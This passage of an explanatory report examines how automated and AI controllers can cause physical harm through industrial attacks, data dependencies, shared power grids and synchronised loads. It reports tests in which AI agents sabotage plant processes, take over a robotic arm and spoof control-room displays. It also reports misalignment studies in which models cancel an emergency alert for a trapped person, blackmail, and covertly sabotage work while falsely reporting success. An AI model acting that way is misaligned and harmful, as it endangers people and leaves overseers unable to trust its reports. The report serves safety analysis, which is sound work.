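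More detailed readings made this easier. Zhou and colleagues gave them to the agents for three of the processes and repeated 90 of the runs. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that reached the goal rose from 38 of 86 to 57 of 89. Plant owners who share detailed live data widely may therefore help attackers, although operators need the same data to notice a fault. The researchers suggest that permission to read monitoring data shouldn't automatically include permission to change anything.

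The automatic protection did not cover some harmful states. The single tank's harmful range began at 85%, but its emergency recovery started only at 90%. The heater's harmful range began at 130 °C and its recovery at 135 °C. In the vessel where both level and temperature were controlled, recovery from a high level adjusted the inlet and drain but not the heater, so the level and temperature could both stay too high. Zhou and colleagues recommend protecting against dangerous regions and combinations of values as well as single extremes.

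The researchers set their own definition of "harmful", and it counts a tank that stays 86% full for half a minute, even though nothing has spilled. The study didn't test whether equipment would break, or whether operators would notice and step in. The 75 successes show that agents can push a process into a state its owner doesn't want, which is most of what a saboteur needs, but some of them would have been harmless in a real plant.

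### Tests on a larger scale

PLCBench started its agents at the PLC, whereas the consultancy Booz Allen started its agents outside the plant's network. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave the AI models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last test they found the arm, took control of it and moved it.

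In one run, a model got from the outer edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Guidance recommends giving an operator more time than that to deal with a single alarm. The test required the models to pause for human approval before any physical action, but a real attacker would not be bound by that requirement.

Some local protections worked for a while. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and an equipment setting blocked a remote motor start in one run, but the models often found another way. In the test of the operators' software, a model took over the control-room display. It also recognised that it could send commands to fourteen devices while the screens showed false information, the same combination that hid Stuxnet.

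According to Pogorelec, the models mostly relied on default passwords and the equipment's own functions, as a skilled engineer could have done, but they worked much faster. The reliance on default passwords is mildly encouraging, because owners can change them without waiting for new technology. The eight-out-of-eight result is a tally of objectives, not attempts, so it doesn't show how often a model would succeed. Moving a robotic arm is also very different from using it to break something.

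Eight days later, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the security company Frenos had given ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts. Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier did so in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, and the strongest American open-weight model did so in 5.2%. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell why some planned better than others. The agents also didn't operate any equipment, and a plan can look complete even if it wouldn't overcome the control loops that made many of the PLCBench runs fail.

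A failed attack can still cause trouble. Sabin points out that industrial equipment may react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so an intruder who is only exploring could disrupt a service. Pogorelec reports that in the six months before October 2026, successful attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states caused pressure loss and flooding, and another attack kept a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days.

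### Do physical constraints protect a plant?

Some scholars think fears about powerful AI pay too little attention to the physical world. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that the idea of an all-powerful AI distracts from better policy. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) summarises part of the argument: superior calculation wouldn't give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. Tess Malone, also at Georgia Tech, writes that AI can't survive or act in the physical world on its own.

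PLCBench partly supports this. Of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value, 62 still failed, largely because the process and its control loop resisted the change. A model's knowledge of chemistry doesn't alter physical limits such as how fast water can drain through a pipe.

An automated controller can cause an accident with only limited control, using equipment that people have already connected to it. If a reactor's owners have given its controller access to a cooling valve, closing that valve is enough unless something else intervenes. The controller doesn't need a robot body or a factory of its own.

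How much protection a physical process gives depends on how it responds to a disturbance. The agents in PLCBench had to hold most of their target states against a loop that pushed the process back toward normal. A reactor that makes its own heat moves further from normal once it loses cooling, so a single command can be enough, without being sustained. An office that loses cooling does little more than get warmer. Mueller's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that software could take over the world's machinery at will, but it gives the owner of a reactor little reassurance. Malone prefers targeted rules for particular fields to one general law on AI. Such rules would suit industrial plants, because the effects of a wrong command differ so much between them.

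### From sabotage to honest error

Most controllers will never be attacked, but any of them can make mistakes. CISA and its partners warn that AI in operational technology can be dangerous even without an attacker, because its model of the plant can become inaccurate over time and it can bypass safety procedures. A bad command that reaches a valve has the same physical effect whether or not anyone intended it. The gaps that PLCBench found in the automatic protection would therefore matter just as much for a controller with no hostile purpose.

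They may even matter more for a controller that learns to save money. If it found that keeping the tank 88% full allowed it to pump at cheaper times, it could hold that level for months without triggering the emergency recovery at 90%. An authorised controller can raise the setpoint to 88%, and the plant's own control loops will then work to keep the tank at that level.

The success rates from attack tests apply much less well to honest error. The 98 PLCBench runs that never read valid data are irrelevant, since an authorised controller can already communicate with its equipment. The 75 successes among the 137 runs that changed a relevant value are more relevant, but those agents were trying to cause harm, while an ordinary controller is usually trying to keep the process within limits. In NRT-Bench, Lee and colleagues separated unsafe actions that the operators took without any attack from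 the attack results, so the attack success rates don't show how often such a team would act unsafely on its own.

Saboteurs can also choose the worst moment, repeat a command when someone corrects it, and hide what they are doing. Accidental errors usually lack this combination, although the 737 MAX came close. The aircraft's MCAS software repeated its command for as long as the false reading lasted, and the same faulty sensor caused errors in the captain's airspeed and altitude displays.

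Passwords and signature checks can keep out an intruder or someone posing as the plant manager, but they would not have stopped MCAS, which had full authority to move the stabiliser. An independent device that closes the inlet valve when the tank is 85% full would prevent overfilling whether an intruder or a cost-saving policy was filling the tank.

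## Damage through information that people and equipment rely on

A device that closes an inlet valve protects a tank because the liquid has to pass through that valve. But some software can cause damage without being connected to a valve, motor or breaker, such as software that raises alarms, looks up addresses, restarts computers or forwards messages. If it does this badly, the people and machines that depend on it may cause physical harm or fail to prevent it.

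### The alarms that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio blacked out parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places in the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

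Control room operators at the utility FirstEnergy couldn't watch every reading from their part of the Ohio grid, so they relied on a program that raised an alarm when equipment switched off or a measurement passed a limit. Shortly after 14:14, the program stalled while processing one event, and new readings piled up behind it until they overflowed the space reserved for them. FirstEnergy had nothing in place to alert the operators that the program had failed, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

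| Time | On the grid | At FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are low, but the lines are working | The alarm program stalls |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | | The main server fails, then its backup; both automatically page the computer staff |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44% of its rated load | The operators get no alarm |
| 15:08 | | The computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
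| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree, at 88% | The operators get no alarm |
| 15:41 | A third line touches a tree, at 93% of its emergency rating | A minute later, an operator tells the computer staff that something is wrong |
| 16:06 | A fourth, overloaded line disconnects and the failure spreads to other states | |

Each time a line disconnected, the remaining lines had to carry its power as well. The operators could have relieved them by cutting off some customers, but they saw no reason to. After the fourth line failed, protective equipment disconnected lines and generators across the region to save them from damage, so the main physical effect was the loss of power.

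FirstEnergy had a backup server for this kind of failure, but the alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, the operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line, so some of the information in the control room was missing and some was false.

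People outside FirstEnergy's control room had better information than its operators. A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned at 14:32 to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected, and phoned again at 15:19 after confirming it. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarm. AEP's staff then decided to treat their own, correct equipment data as a "fluke". FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed but didn't tell the operators. When the computer staff restarted the main server, its diagnostics listed every program as running, and they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

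The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. It had a program that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. Another program used those estimates to work out which lines would overload if another line failed. An analyst switched off the five-minute schedule to fix a fault, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. The tools were not fully back in service until 16:04, two minutes before the failure spread.

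Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The investigators' modelling indicates that cutting load around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the fourth line in service. By 15:46 the cut would have had to be at least 1,500 megawatts, and it may already have been too late. The reliability rules gave the operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after the first line failed, but the second line failed 26 minutes after the first. The operators also didn't routinely calculate what would happen if another line went down.

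NERC, the industry body that set those rules, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or failed to do. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, for poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees, as The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reported. That is a fair way to assign responsibility, but the software still mattered. The task force names the computer failures that left the operators unaware, together with the tree contacts, as the most important causes.

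The alarm program applied limits that people had set, and its last major update was in 1998. A program that wrote its own policy could also fail to show operators an alarm, but without crashing. If it used records of alarms that operators had dismissed to learn which ones to hide, it might hide a rare but serious alarm that resembled them, while working as designed. A second alarm that detects when the program stops would have helped in 2003, but it would miss this fault because the program would still be running.

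### A database that nobody could find

Programs usually contact each other by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates each name into a numerical address. On 19 October 2025, Amazon's automation deleted every address for the regional name of DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon cloud services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the deletion happened.

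One program, the Planner, regularly wrote plans that listed which machines should receive the database's traffic and in what proportions. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies worked independently so that a failure of one wouldn't stop the others. Just before midnight, Pacific time, two of them interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
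2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor applied its old plan over the newer one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The other Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and all the addresses went with it.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them. They found the source of the outage within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but many services that depended on the database took much longer to recover. The system that starts new virtual machines had to renew its link with a huge number of physical servers. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. New virtual machines didn't start normally again until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the addresses were corrected. Restoring data exactly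 therefore does not always restore the systems that relied on it.

AWS's account covers cloud services but not the equipment that customers had connected to them. It does mention that callers to companies using Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence. If a gas supplier took emergency calls through that service, someone reporting a leak might not have got through.

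The effect on a machine would depend on what it does by default when it cannot get data. Suppose the pump station at the underpass kept its operating schedule in the database, and the deleted address made its request for the schedule fail. If its software used the last schedule it had received, the station could probably run through the outage without trouble. If the software kept the pumps off while it waited for an answer, a storm that night could have flooded the road. Amazon's engineers would have had no way of knowing that the pumps were idle or that the water was rising.

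The harm might also come later. Virtual machines that were already running when the outage began kept working, but attempts to start new ones failed. A station with its schedule in memory might likewise work for hours, then fail to restart after a brief power loss. Some of Amazon's data-warehouse systems also ran into trouble during the outage when their login credentials expired and the automation couldn't start replacement machines.

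Amazon's automation wrote its own policy only in a limited sense. The Planner generated new traffic plans without a person approving each one, but it used a method that engineers had programmed. Engineers had also written the rules for applying and deleting plans, and the fault was in those rules. Amazon switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix them.

### Restarting a computer that runs a process

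Security software meant to protect a physical process can also interrupt it. Security guidelines for industrial plants mostly leave it to human operators to respond to intruders. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to respond by itself. They built a software copy of a small plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two simulated water tanks.

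Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of data packets. One covers traffic between the sections of the network, three cover the supervisory computers, and two cover the PLCs. The agent can't see the intruder or how much water is in the tanks. After each set of counts, it either does nothing or resets one supervisory computer, one tank process, or everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its address and passwords, which shuts the intruder out but can briefly interrupt the plant.

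The agent learned when to reset through reinforcement learning, without human-written rules. It therefore wrote its own policy, within a list of actions and a scale of penalties that Le and Stadler set. The penalty is 10 for each 30-second period with a corrupted tank process, 3 for resetting a tank process, 2 for resetting a supervisory computer, and 12 for resetting the whole system. An intruder's progress through the supervisory computers also adds a penalty. The agent learns to minimize the expected total.

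These numbers determine how much suspicion justifies a reset. Let q be the probability that an intruder has corrupted a tank process. Waiting one more period has an expected cost of 10q from that process, and resetting it costs 3. Looking only one period ahead, a reset is worthwhile if

10q > 3, or q > 0.3

At 31%, the agent would more likely than not be resetting a healthy process. Looking further ahead can justify a reset on weaker evidence, because a corrupted process stays corrupted until someone resets it, although waiting may bring better evidence. Acting on a 31% suspicion is reasonable if a reset does little harm. But the penalty for a reset is 3 whether the tank is idle or almost full.

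Suppose the agent protects the 10 m³ tank that fills at 0.5 m³ per minute. Unusual traffic, perhaps from a contractor's laptop, changes the packet counts, and the agent infers an intrusion. It restarts the PLC just as the PLC is about to close the inlet valve at 9 m³. The restart takes two minutes, during which the valve stays open and the tank fills. The valve then needs 30 seconds to close, so 0.25 m³ spills, although the agent never sent a command to the valve. A spring that closes the valve when the PLC's signal fails would prevent the spill, as long as the restart interrupts the signal.

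Le and Stadler say their work doesn't yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints when they test the method on industrial equipment. Their model also assumes that every action takes effect immediately, so it has no equivalent of the two-minute restart.

Within those limits, the agent did well. The researchers tested it against three types of simulated attacker, with 20 runs for each. The best version kept 500 guesses about the state of the network, updated them every period, and had costs close to those of an agent that could see everything, including the attacker's actions. But the agent needs a model of the attacker's behavior to update its guesses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*), and a real intruder might behave differently.

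The traffic model was also simplified. The researchers estimated that a full model would need about 100 million measurements, and they had 40,000, from 14 days of running the network. Every test run included an attacker, so the results don't show how often the agent would restart a plant that nobody was attacking. Most plants are rarely under attack, so any false alarms would add up.

There is still a good case for automatic responses, because an intruder as fast as the AI models in Booz Allen's test could reach the control zone before an operator had worked out what the first alert meant. It seems reasonable to automate resetting a supervisory computer if the PLCs can run safely without it. But the decision to reset a tank process should at least depend on the level in the tank, which the agent doesn't measure.

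### An emergency call that never goes out

A controller can also do harm by withholding a message from the people who would have responded to it. Anthropic tested this in a 2025 study of *agentic misalignment*, its term for an AI agent choosing a harmful action to achieve its goals or avoid being replaced. In the scenario, as Lawfare describes it, a model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it considered unimportant. An executive became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. This triggered an automatic call to emergency services, but the call had to pass through the model first.

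Lawfare reports that the models, on average, chose to cancel the alert. The room and the executive were fictional. In a real building, no rescuers would set out after the alert was cancelled, nobody would open the door, and the person inside would die from lack of oxygen. The model would not need to control the door or the air supply. Unlike false messages to plant operators, which make people do the wrong thing, a cancelled alert keeps the people who could help from knowing that anyone needs it.

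The setting was highly artificial, which limits how far the result applies to real deployments. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, criticise the study's scenarios as contrived and too few. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic think the older models treated such prompts as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction might. This explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring, because a real emergency is also dramatic, and a model that responds to it as fiction could still cancel the call.

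Later tests don't show whether newer models would do the same. Anthropic included an attempted-murder scenario in its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 but didn't publish the full results. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real extreme situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Kutasov and colleagues tested for three related kinds of misconduct, namely blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations, and the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%. Training the model to give users thoughtful advice on their own dilemmas worked about as well, with far less data. This is good evidence that training can reduce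 such behaviour, though none of the three tests involved an emergency.

Zhang and colleagues ran ten newer models through 35 less dramatic office scenarios, 25 times each. The models came across the threat and the opportunity for misconduct while doing routine tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most often, and the gap across the tests reached 62 percentage points. An owner therefore can't assume that one model's good record applies to another.

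Falsified reports may be a more realistic danger than a cancelled rescue. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI laboratory in which an agent objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, in one case replacing a data file with zeros and then reporting that the run had completed successfully. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the ten other models made none in 200. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios likely to produce failures and tailored some details to particular models. The equivalent at a plant would be an agent that reports a successful test of the trip system when no test took place, leaving engineers to rely on protection that might not work.

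People gave the models in the emergency scenario their role and the power to cancel this alert, but no rule telling them to do so. Each model decided for itself what to do. That decision applied to one case and was not a lasting policy, but an engineer still had no written rule to inspect beforehand.

A learned policy could cancel a real alert even if self-preservation is not one of its goals. Suppose 99 of every 100 alerts are false alarms, and a company trains a filter to classify as many alerts correctly as possible. A filter that cancels every alert is right 99% of the time. If a missed emergency and an unnecessary call count as equally bad errors, that filter could score very well even though it cancels every real alert.

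### What a permission list leaves out

Organisations commonly control software with a list of permissions. Each entry names a program, an operation and the thing on which the program may perform it. The list for the systems above might look like this:

```
traffic planner:   may delete old address plans
security agent:    may restart plant computers
alert monitor:     may cancel alerts
```

Every entry on the list is reasonable. The list records what a program can change but not who relies on those things. No entry mentions a pump, a tank or a trapped person, so an auditor who searched the list for dangerous equipment would find nothing.

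Some of the harm comes from a program failing to act. FirstEnergy's alarm program needed no special permission to stop sending alarms, and removing its permissions would have made things worse because the operators needed it to work. Permission lists limit what software may do, so they are poorly suited to software that causes harm when it stops working.

The risk of a permission also depends on when it is used. Restarting a PLC is harmless while the tank is idle but dangerous while it is filling, and an ordinary permission list does not account for the tank's level. Engineers can add such conditions if they know which physical facts matter.

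### Tracing a data change to a physical effect

Engineers can find those facts by drawing a map of dependencies. Each item on the map is a piece of data, a service, a person or a machine. An arrow from A to B means B relies on A. The controller may have physical reach if the arrows lead from something it can change to something that can hurt people or damage property.

Suppose the council that owns the pump station uses an AI agent to tidy its equipment records. Two identical pumps stand side by side, and the agent deletes the record for pump 2 as a duplicate. Its only permission is to edit a database. Following the arrows gives this chain:

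| What changes | What relies on it | Result | What might reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record for pump 2 disappears | Maintenance-scheduling software | It issues no service order for pump 2 | A yearly count of pumps against records |
| The service order is missing | Technicians | They don't clean pump 2 | A technician who services pump 1 and looks next to it |
| Debris builds up in pump 2 | The station's controller | It starts the pump in a storm, and the pump jams | A regular test run |
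| The station pumps half as much water | Drivers in the underpass | The road floods | A depth sensor that closes a barrier |

The deleted record is easy to restore for months, and nobody is in danger during that time. Restoring it before the next service visit would probably prevent the flood, but restoring it during the storm would achieve nothing, so the time available to fix the mistake depends on when the storm comes.

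A large organisation can't trace every effect of every piece of data, because nearly everything is eventually connected. It can instead start from the worst possible accidents and work backwards. For the underpass, engineers would ask what keeps the road dry, what the pumps need to run, and who or what supplies each need. They can stop following a branch when they reach something that works without outside information, such as a float switch, as long as they test it.

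For each arrow, they need to ask what happens if the information is missing, late or wrong, because the effects can differ. Amazon had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A pump station may likewise handle a lost depth reading but not one that stays at 0.4 metres while the water rises.

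A diagram of physical connections won't show every way that one failure can contribute to another. At 14:02 on the day of the 2003 blackout, a line in southern Ohio disconnected. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that this had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. But MISO, the coordinator that was supposed to warn FirstEnergy of problems, used a program that still listed the line as working. The program's calculations no longer matched the measurements, so it couldn't produce a valid estimate of the grid's state. The line's outdated status therefore helped keep MISO from detecting the problems.

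The map should also include the tools that people would use to recover. In the Amazon outage, engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could make further progress, and customers couldn't open support cases. Systems that are far apart can also depend on the same service. Some data-warehouse customers in every region of the world temporarily lost access because their systems checked users' identities through northern Virginia.

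People forget dependencies or never learn of them, so the map needs testing. The council could disconnect the pump station from the cloud on a dry day and watch what it does, then feed it a plausible but false depth reading while someone stands by the pumps. AWS plans similar tests of its own software, which will exercise the recovery process that broke down. Such tests are harder for a reactor, so engineers would have to rely more on simulation and planned shutdowns.

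A self-generated policy can make the map of dependencies out of date, because the policy determines which information a controller uses. If the pump station learns to lower the water in its pit before rain, it starts to depend on a weather forecast that did not affect it the week before. Whoever edits the forecast can now influence the pumps, even though nobody has given any program a new permission. The council would have to trace the dependencies again whenever the policy begins to use a new input. This change is much easier to notice in readable rules than in a retrained neural network.

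## Damage through shared power supply and simultaneous action

Controllers can affect each other without exchanging data if they act on the same room, water main or power grid. Suppose two blocks of flats draw from one water main, and each has a booster pump that speeds up when the pressure falls. When one pump speeds up, it lowers the pressure in the main, so the other speeds up too. Either pump would be harmless on its own, but together they may lower the pressure so far that dirty groundwater seeps into the main through leaks. A map of which controllers use each other's data would not show the link between the two pumps.

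### Three rules in one house

The same thing can happen in a single room. Take an invented home-automation system that has learned three rules:

```
if (humidity > 65%) then run the extractor fan
if (outdoor temperature < 5 °C) then close the air vents
if (room temperature < 19 °C) then light the gas heater
```

The heater's exhaust, which can contain carbon monoxide, normally rises through a flue. Enough air leaks in around the doors to supply the heater, but not the fan as well. On a cold, damp evening, the system closes the vents, lights the heater and starts the fan. The fan then pulls replacement air down the flue, bringing the exhaust into the room.

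A program that looked for contradictory commands to one device would find nothing, because each rule controls a different device. Checking the rules in pairs would also miss the danger, since any two of them are safe without the third. A house with 30 rules has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A computer can check them all quickly, but only if it has a model of how each action changes the air pressure, which isn't included in any of the rules. A cruder checker could flag every group of rules that affects the same room. It would catch this danger but also flag many harmless combinations, and the owner might soon ignore its warnings.

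### Why a grid has only seconds

On a power grid, far more devices interact and there is much less time to correct a mistake. The wires store almost no electricity, so generators have to produce power at the moment people use it. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the motion of the generators themselves. They slow down, and the grid's frequency (normally 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe) falls with them. If demand suddenly drops, they speed up. The frequency f initially changes at the rate

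df/dt = f × ΔP / (2E)

where ΔP is supply minus demand and E is the energy of motion in all the spinning machines.

Suppose the rotating machines on an island's 60 Hz grid store 20,000 megajoules of kinetic energy, and supply suddenly falls 400 MW short of demand. The frequency drops by 60 × 400 / (2 × 20,000) = 0.6 Hz per second, so it reaches 59.4 Hz after about one second if nothing responds. SemiAnalysis describes how the Texas grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz when extreme cold raised demand and knocked out gas plants. Nine minutes at that level would have triggered protective breakers and caused a blackout lasting days. The grid operator prevented this by cutting off homes and businesses until demand matched the remaining supply.

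Grids keep fast reserves, such as batteries and generators running below full power, to stop a sudden fall in frequency. Operators size these reserves mainly to cover the failure of a large power station or line. On the island, the process safety time could be a few seconds.

### A hundred thousand water heaters

Now suppose 100,000 homes on the island have 4 kW electric water heaters. Each heater writes its own rule for keeping the bill low. They all receive the same price signal and all arrive at the same rule:

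```
if (price < 10 cents per kWh) and (water < 60 °C)
then heat
```

When the price drops at 1 a.m., every heater starts. Demand jumps at once by 100,000 × 4 kW = 400 MW, which is the shortfall in the calculation above. Testing one heater would not have revealed the problem, even over thousands of nights without a failure, because one heater adds only 4 kW and the test would not include all the others starting at the same time.

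If the starts were spread evenly over 20 minutes, 5,000 heaters would start each minute, adding 20 MW a minute. The total would still reach 400 MW if each heater ran for more than 20 minutes, but the generators would have time to respond, though they may need a lot of it. The chip maker NVIDIA gives a range of one to 90 minutes for generation to respond to a sudden rise in demand. A longer spread also lowers the peak. If each heater runs for half an hour and the starts are spread over two hours, about a quarter of the heaters run at once, and demand rises by 100 MW.

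The heaters could stagger their starts without communicating if each waited a random time before switching on. But a controller that learns to minimise its own bill has no incentive to keep the delay, because waiting may use up some of the hours when electricity is cheap, and the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid.

The price signal can make matters worse if it responds to demand. Suppose the extra 400 MW pushes the price above 10 cents five minutes later. All the heaters stop, demand and the price fall, and the heaters restart. Demand could swing by 400 MW every few minutes even though every heater is following its rule.

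Heaters can synchronise even without a price signal. After a long power cut, the water in most tanks is cold, so most heaters start as soon as the power returns.

### Data centres that disconnect together

A data centre supplies cloud services that other systems depend on, but it is also a very large electrical load. In July 2024 a dip in voltage acted as a common signal for data centres in northern Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to two automatic rules:

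```
power line:   after a fault, try to reconnect,
              up to three times from each end
data centre:  after three voltage dips in one minute,
              switch to backup power and stay there
```

Both rules are sensible. Many faults on power lines are brief, so reconnecting often restores the supply. Repeated dips may mean that the grid is about to fail, so a data centre protects its computers by switching to its own generators.

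On 10 July a surge-protection device on a 230-kilovolt line failed permanently. Each attempt to reconnect the line caused another fault, for a total of six in 82 seconds. The grid's protection worked properly and cleared each fault in less than a tenth of a second. But the first three voltage dips came within 16 seconds, and at the third, about 1,260 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid at once. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, from 60 data centres according to Data Center Dynamics. Much of this load stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand.

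A sudden loss of demand can harm a grid because generators keep producing the power for a while. *Energy Connects' Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares it to a large nuclear plant starting up immediately and without warning. In this case the frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal by disconnecting capacitors that had been raising it. NERC warns that such loads could also cause trouble by returning too quickly, as the water heaters would after a power cut.

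A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports that another 230-kilovolt line failed in northern Virginia and that about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The timeline in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that the load disconnected in two waves. The first group of data centres removed 2,970 MW, which reduced the power flowing and raised the voltage. A second group reacted to these effects 67 seconds later and disconnected another 1,099 MW.

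The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM was back within its limits after nine minutes, well under the 30 allowed. Neither event caused significant harm. By the same proportions, 400 MW of water heaters would have moved this huge grid's frequency by only about 0.01 Hz, but they could still have overloaded their neighbourhood transformers.

How far a cascade spreads depends on g, the further load that disconnects because of each megawatt lost. In the 2026 event, a first wave of 2,970 MW led to a second of 1,099 MW, so g was about 0.37. If g stays constant and below 1, each wave is smaller than the last, and the total approaches the first wave divided by (1 − g). That would have been about 4,700 MW here, but the cascade stopped earlier, as automatic devices and operators reduced the voltage. If g is 1 or more, the waves don't shrink, and devices keep disconnecting until something stops the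 cascade or none are left.

The ratio depends partly on how much the devices' settings vary. A small voltage rise disconnects only a few devices if their voltage limits differ widely, but it may disconnect all or none of a thousand controllers that have learned the same limit from the same data.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

Generators disconnected in a cascade on 28 April 2025, blacking out mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, and the collapse took less than 90 seconds, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, Digital Substation reports.

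AI did not cause the blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the final report of a panel of 49 experts in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel blamed a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in generators' output and generators disconnecting. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) single out the grid's inability to control high voltage as a key factor.

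Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it to bring the voltage down. But EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, explained soon after the blackout that most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed *power factor*. Their reactive power therefore followed their output and did not respond to the voltage. For many years, Spain had required plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability.

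Suppose one of these plants is absorbing reactive power when the voltage passes its safety limit. Its protection system disconnects it, which may well save its equipment. But the plant then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for its neighbours and pushes some of them past their limits, and they disconnect and raise the voltage further.

In the half-hour before the collapse, the operators took steps to calm two periods of oscillation. Those steps had a similar side effect, raising the voltage across the network, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*, which covers the panel's earlier factual report.

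The case is evidence about automatic devices in general, but it provides little evidence of how often self-generated policies would fail this way. If anything, it was easier to investigate than a failure of such policies would be, because the settings of conventional protection stay the same until someone changes them. Even so, the panel needed about ten months to produce its final report. If the plants had been retraining their policies every night, the panel would also have had to find out which version each plant was running on the day of the incident.

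### Power swings from AI training

Data centers can disturb a grid even while they stay connected to it. During the training of a large AI model, tens of thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. Their power use is close to its maximum while they calculate and can fall almost to idle while they exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports measurements of this pattern from real training runs and estimates that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

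The frequency of changes in load matters as well as their size. Parts of a grid have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can build up a large oscillation, just as gentle pushes at the right moments make a child on a swing go higher. In the training run analysed, most of the variation in load was between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

| Natural frequency | What oscillates | Overlap with the measured swings |
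|---|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Regions of the grid, against each other over long lines | Yes |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or close together | Yes |
| About 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine's shaft, twisting against each other | No |

Shaft damage, in the last row, is the most alarming possibility, because prolonged twisting can crack or break a shaft. Choukse and colleagues describe the measured swings as close to the natural frequencies of turbine shafts, but their own figures show a clear gap between the two. The danger is still worth checking for, because other training jobs may have a faster rhythm and an abrupt swing also contains weaker components at higher frequencies. The evidence for oscillations between regions is better. In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW that stopped only when the unit went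 out of service. It caused no serious disruption, but a large training job could produce a bigger swing.

The team tested several remedies. One program, Firefly, gives the chips pointless calculations whenever their power use drops, which slowed the real work by less than 5%. Newer chips can hold their power use above a set minimum. In a simulation, setting that minimum at 90% of the chips' rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Batteries beside the computers waste much less energy but cost more to install. The researchers recommend combining batteries with power smoothing on the chips.

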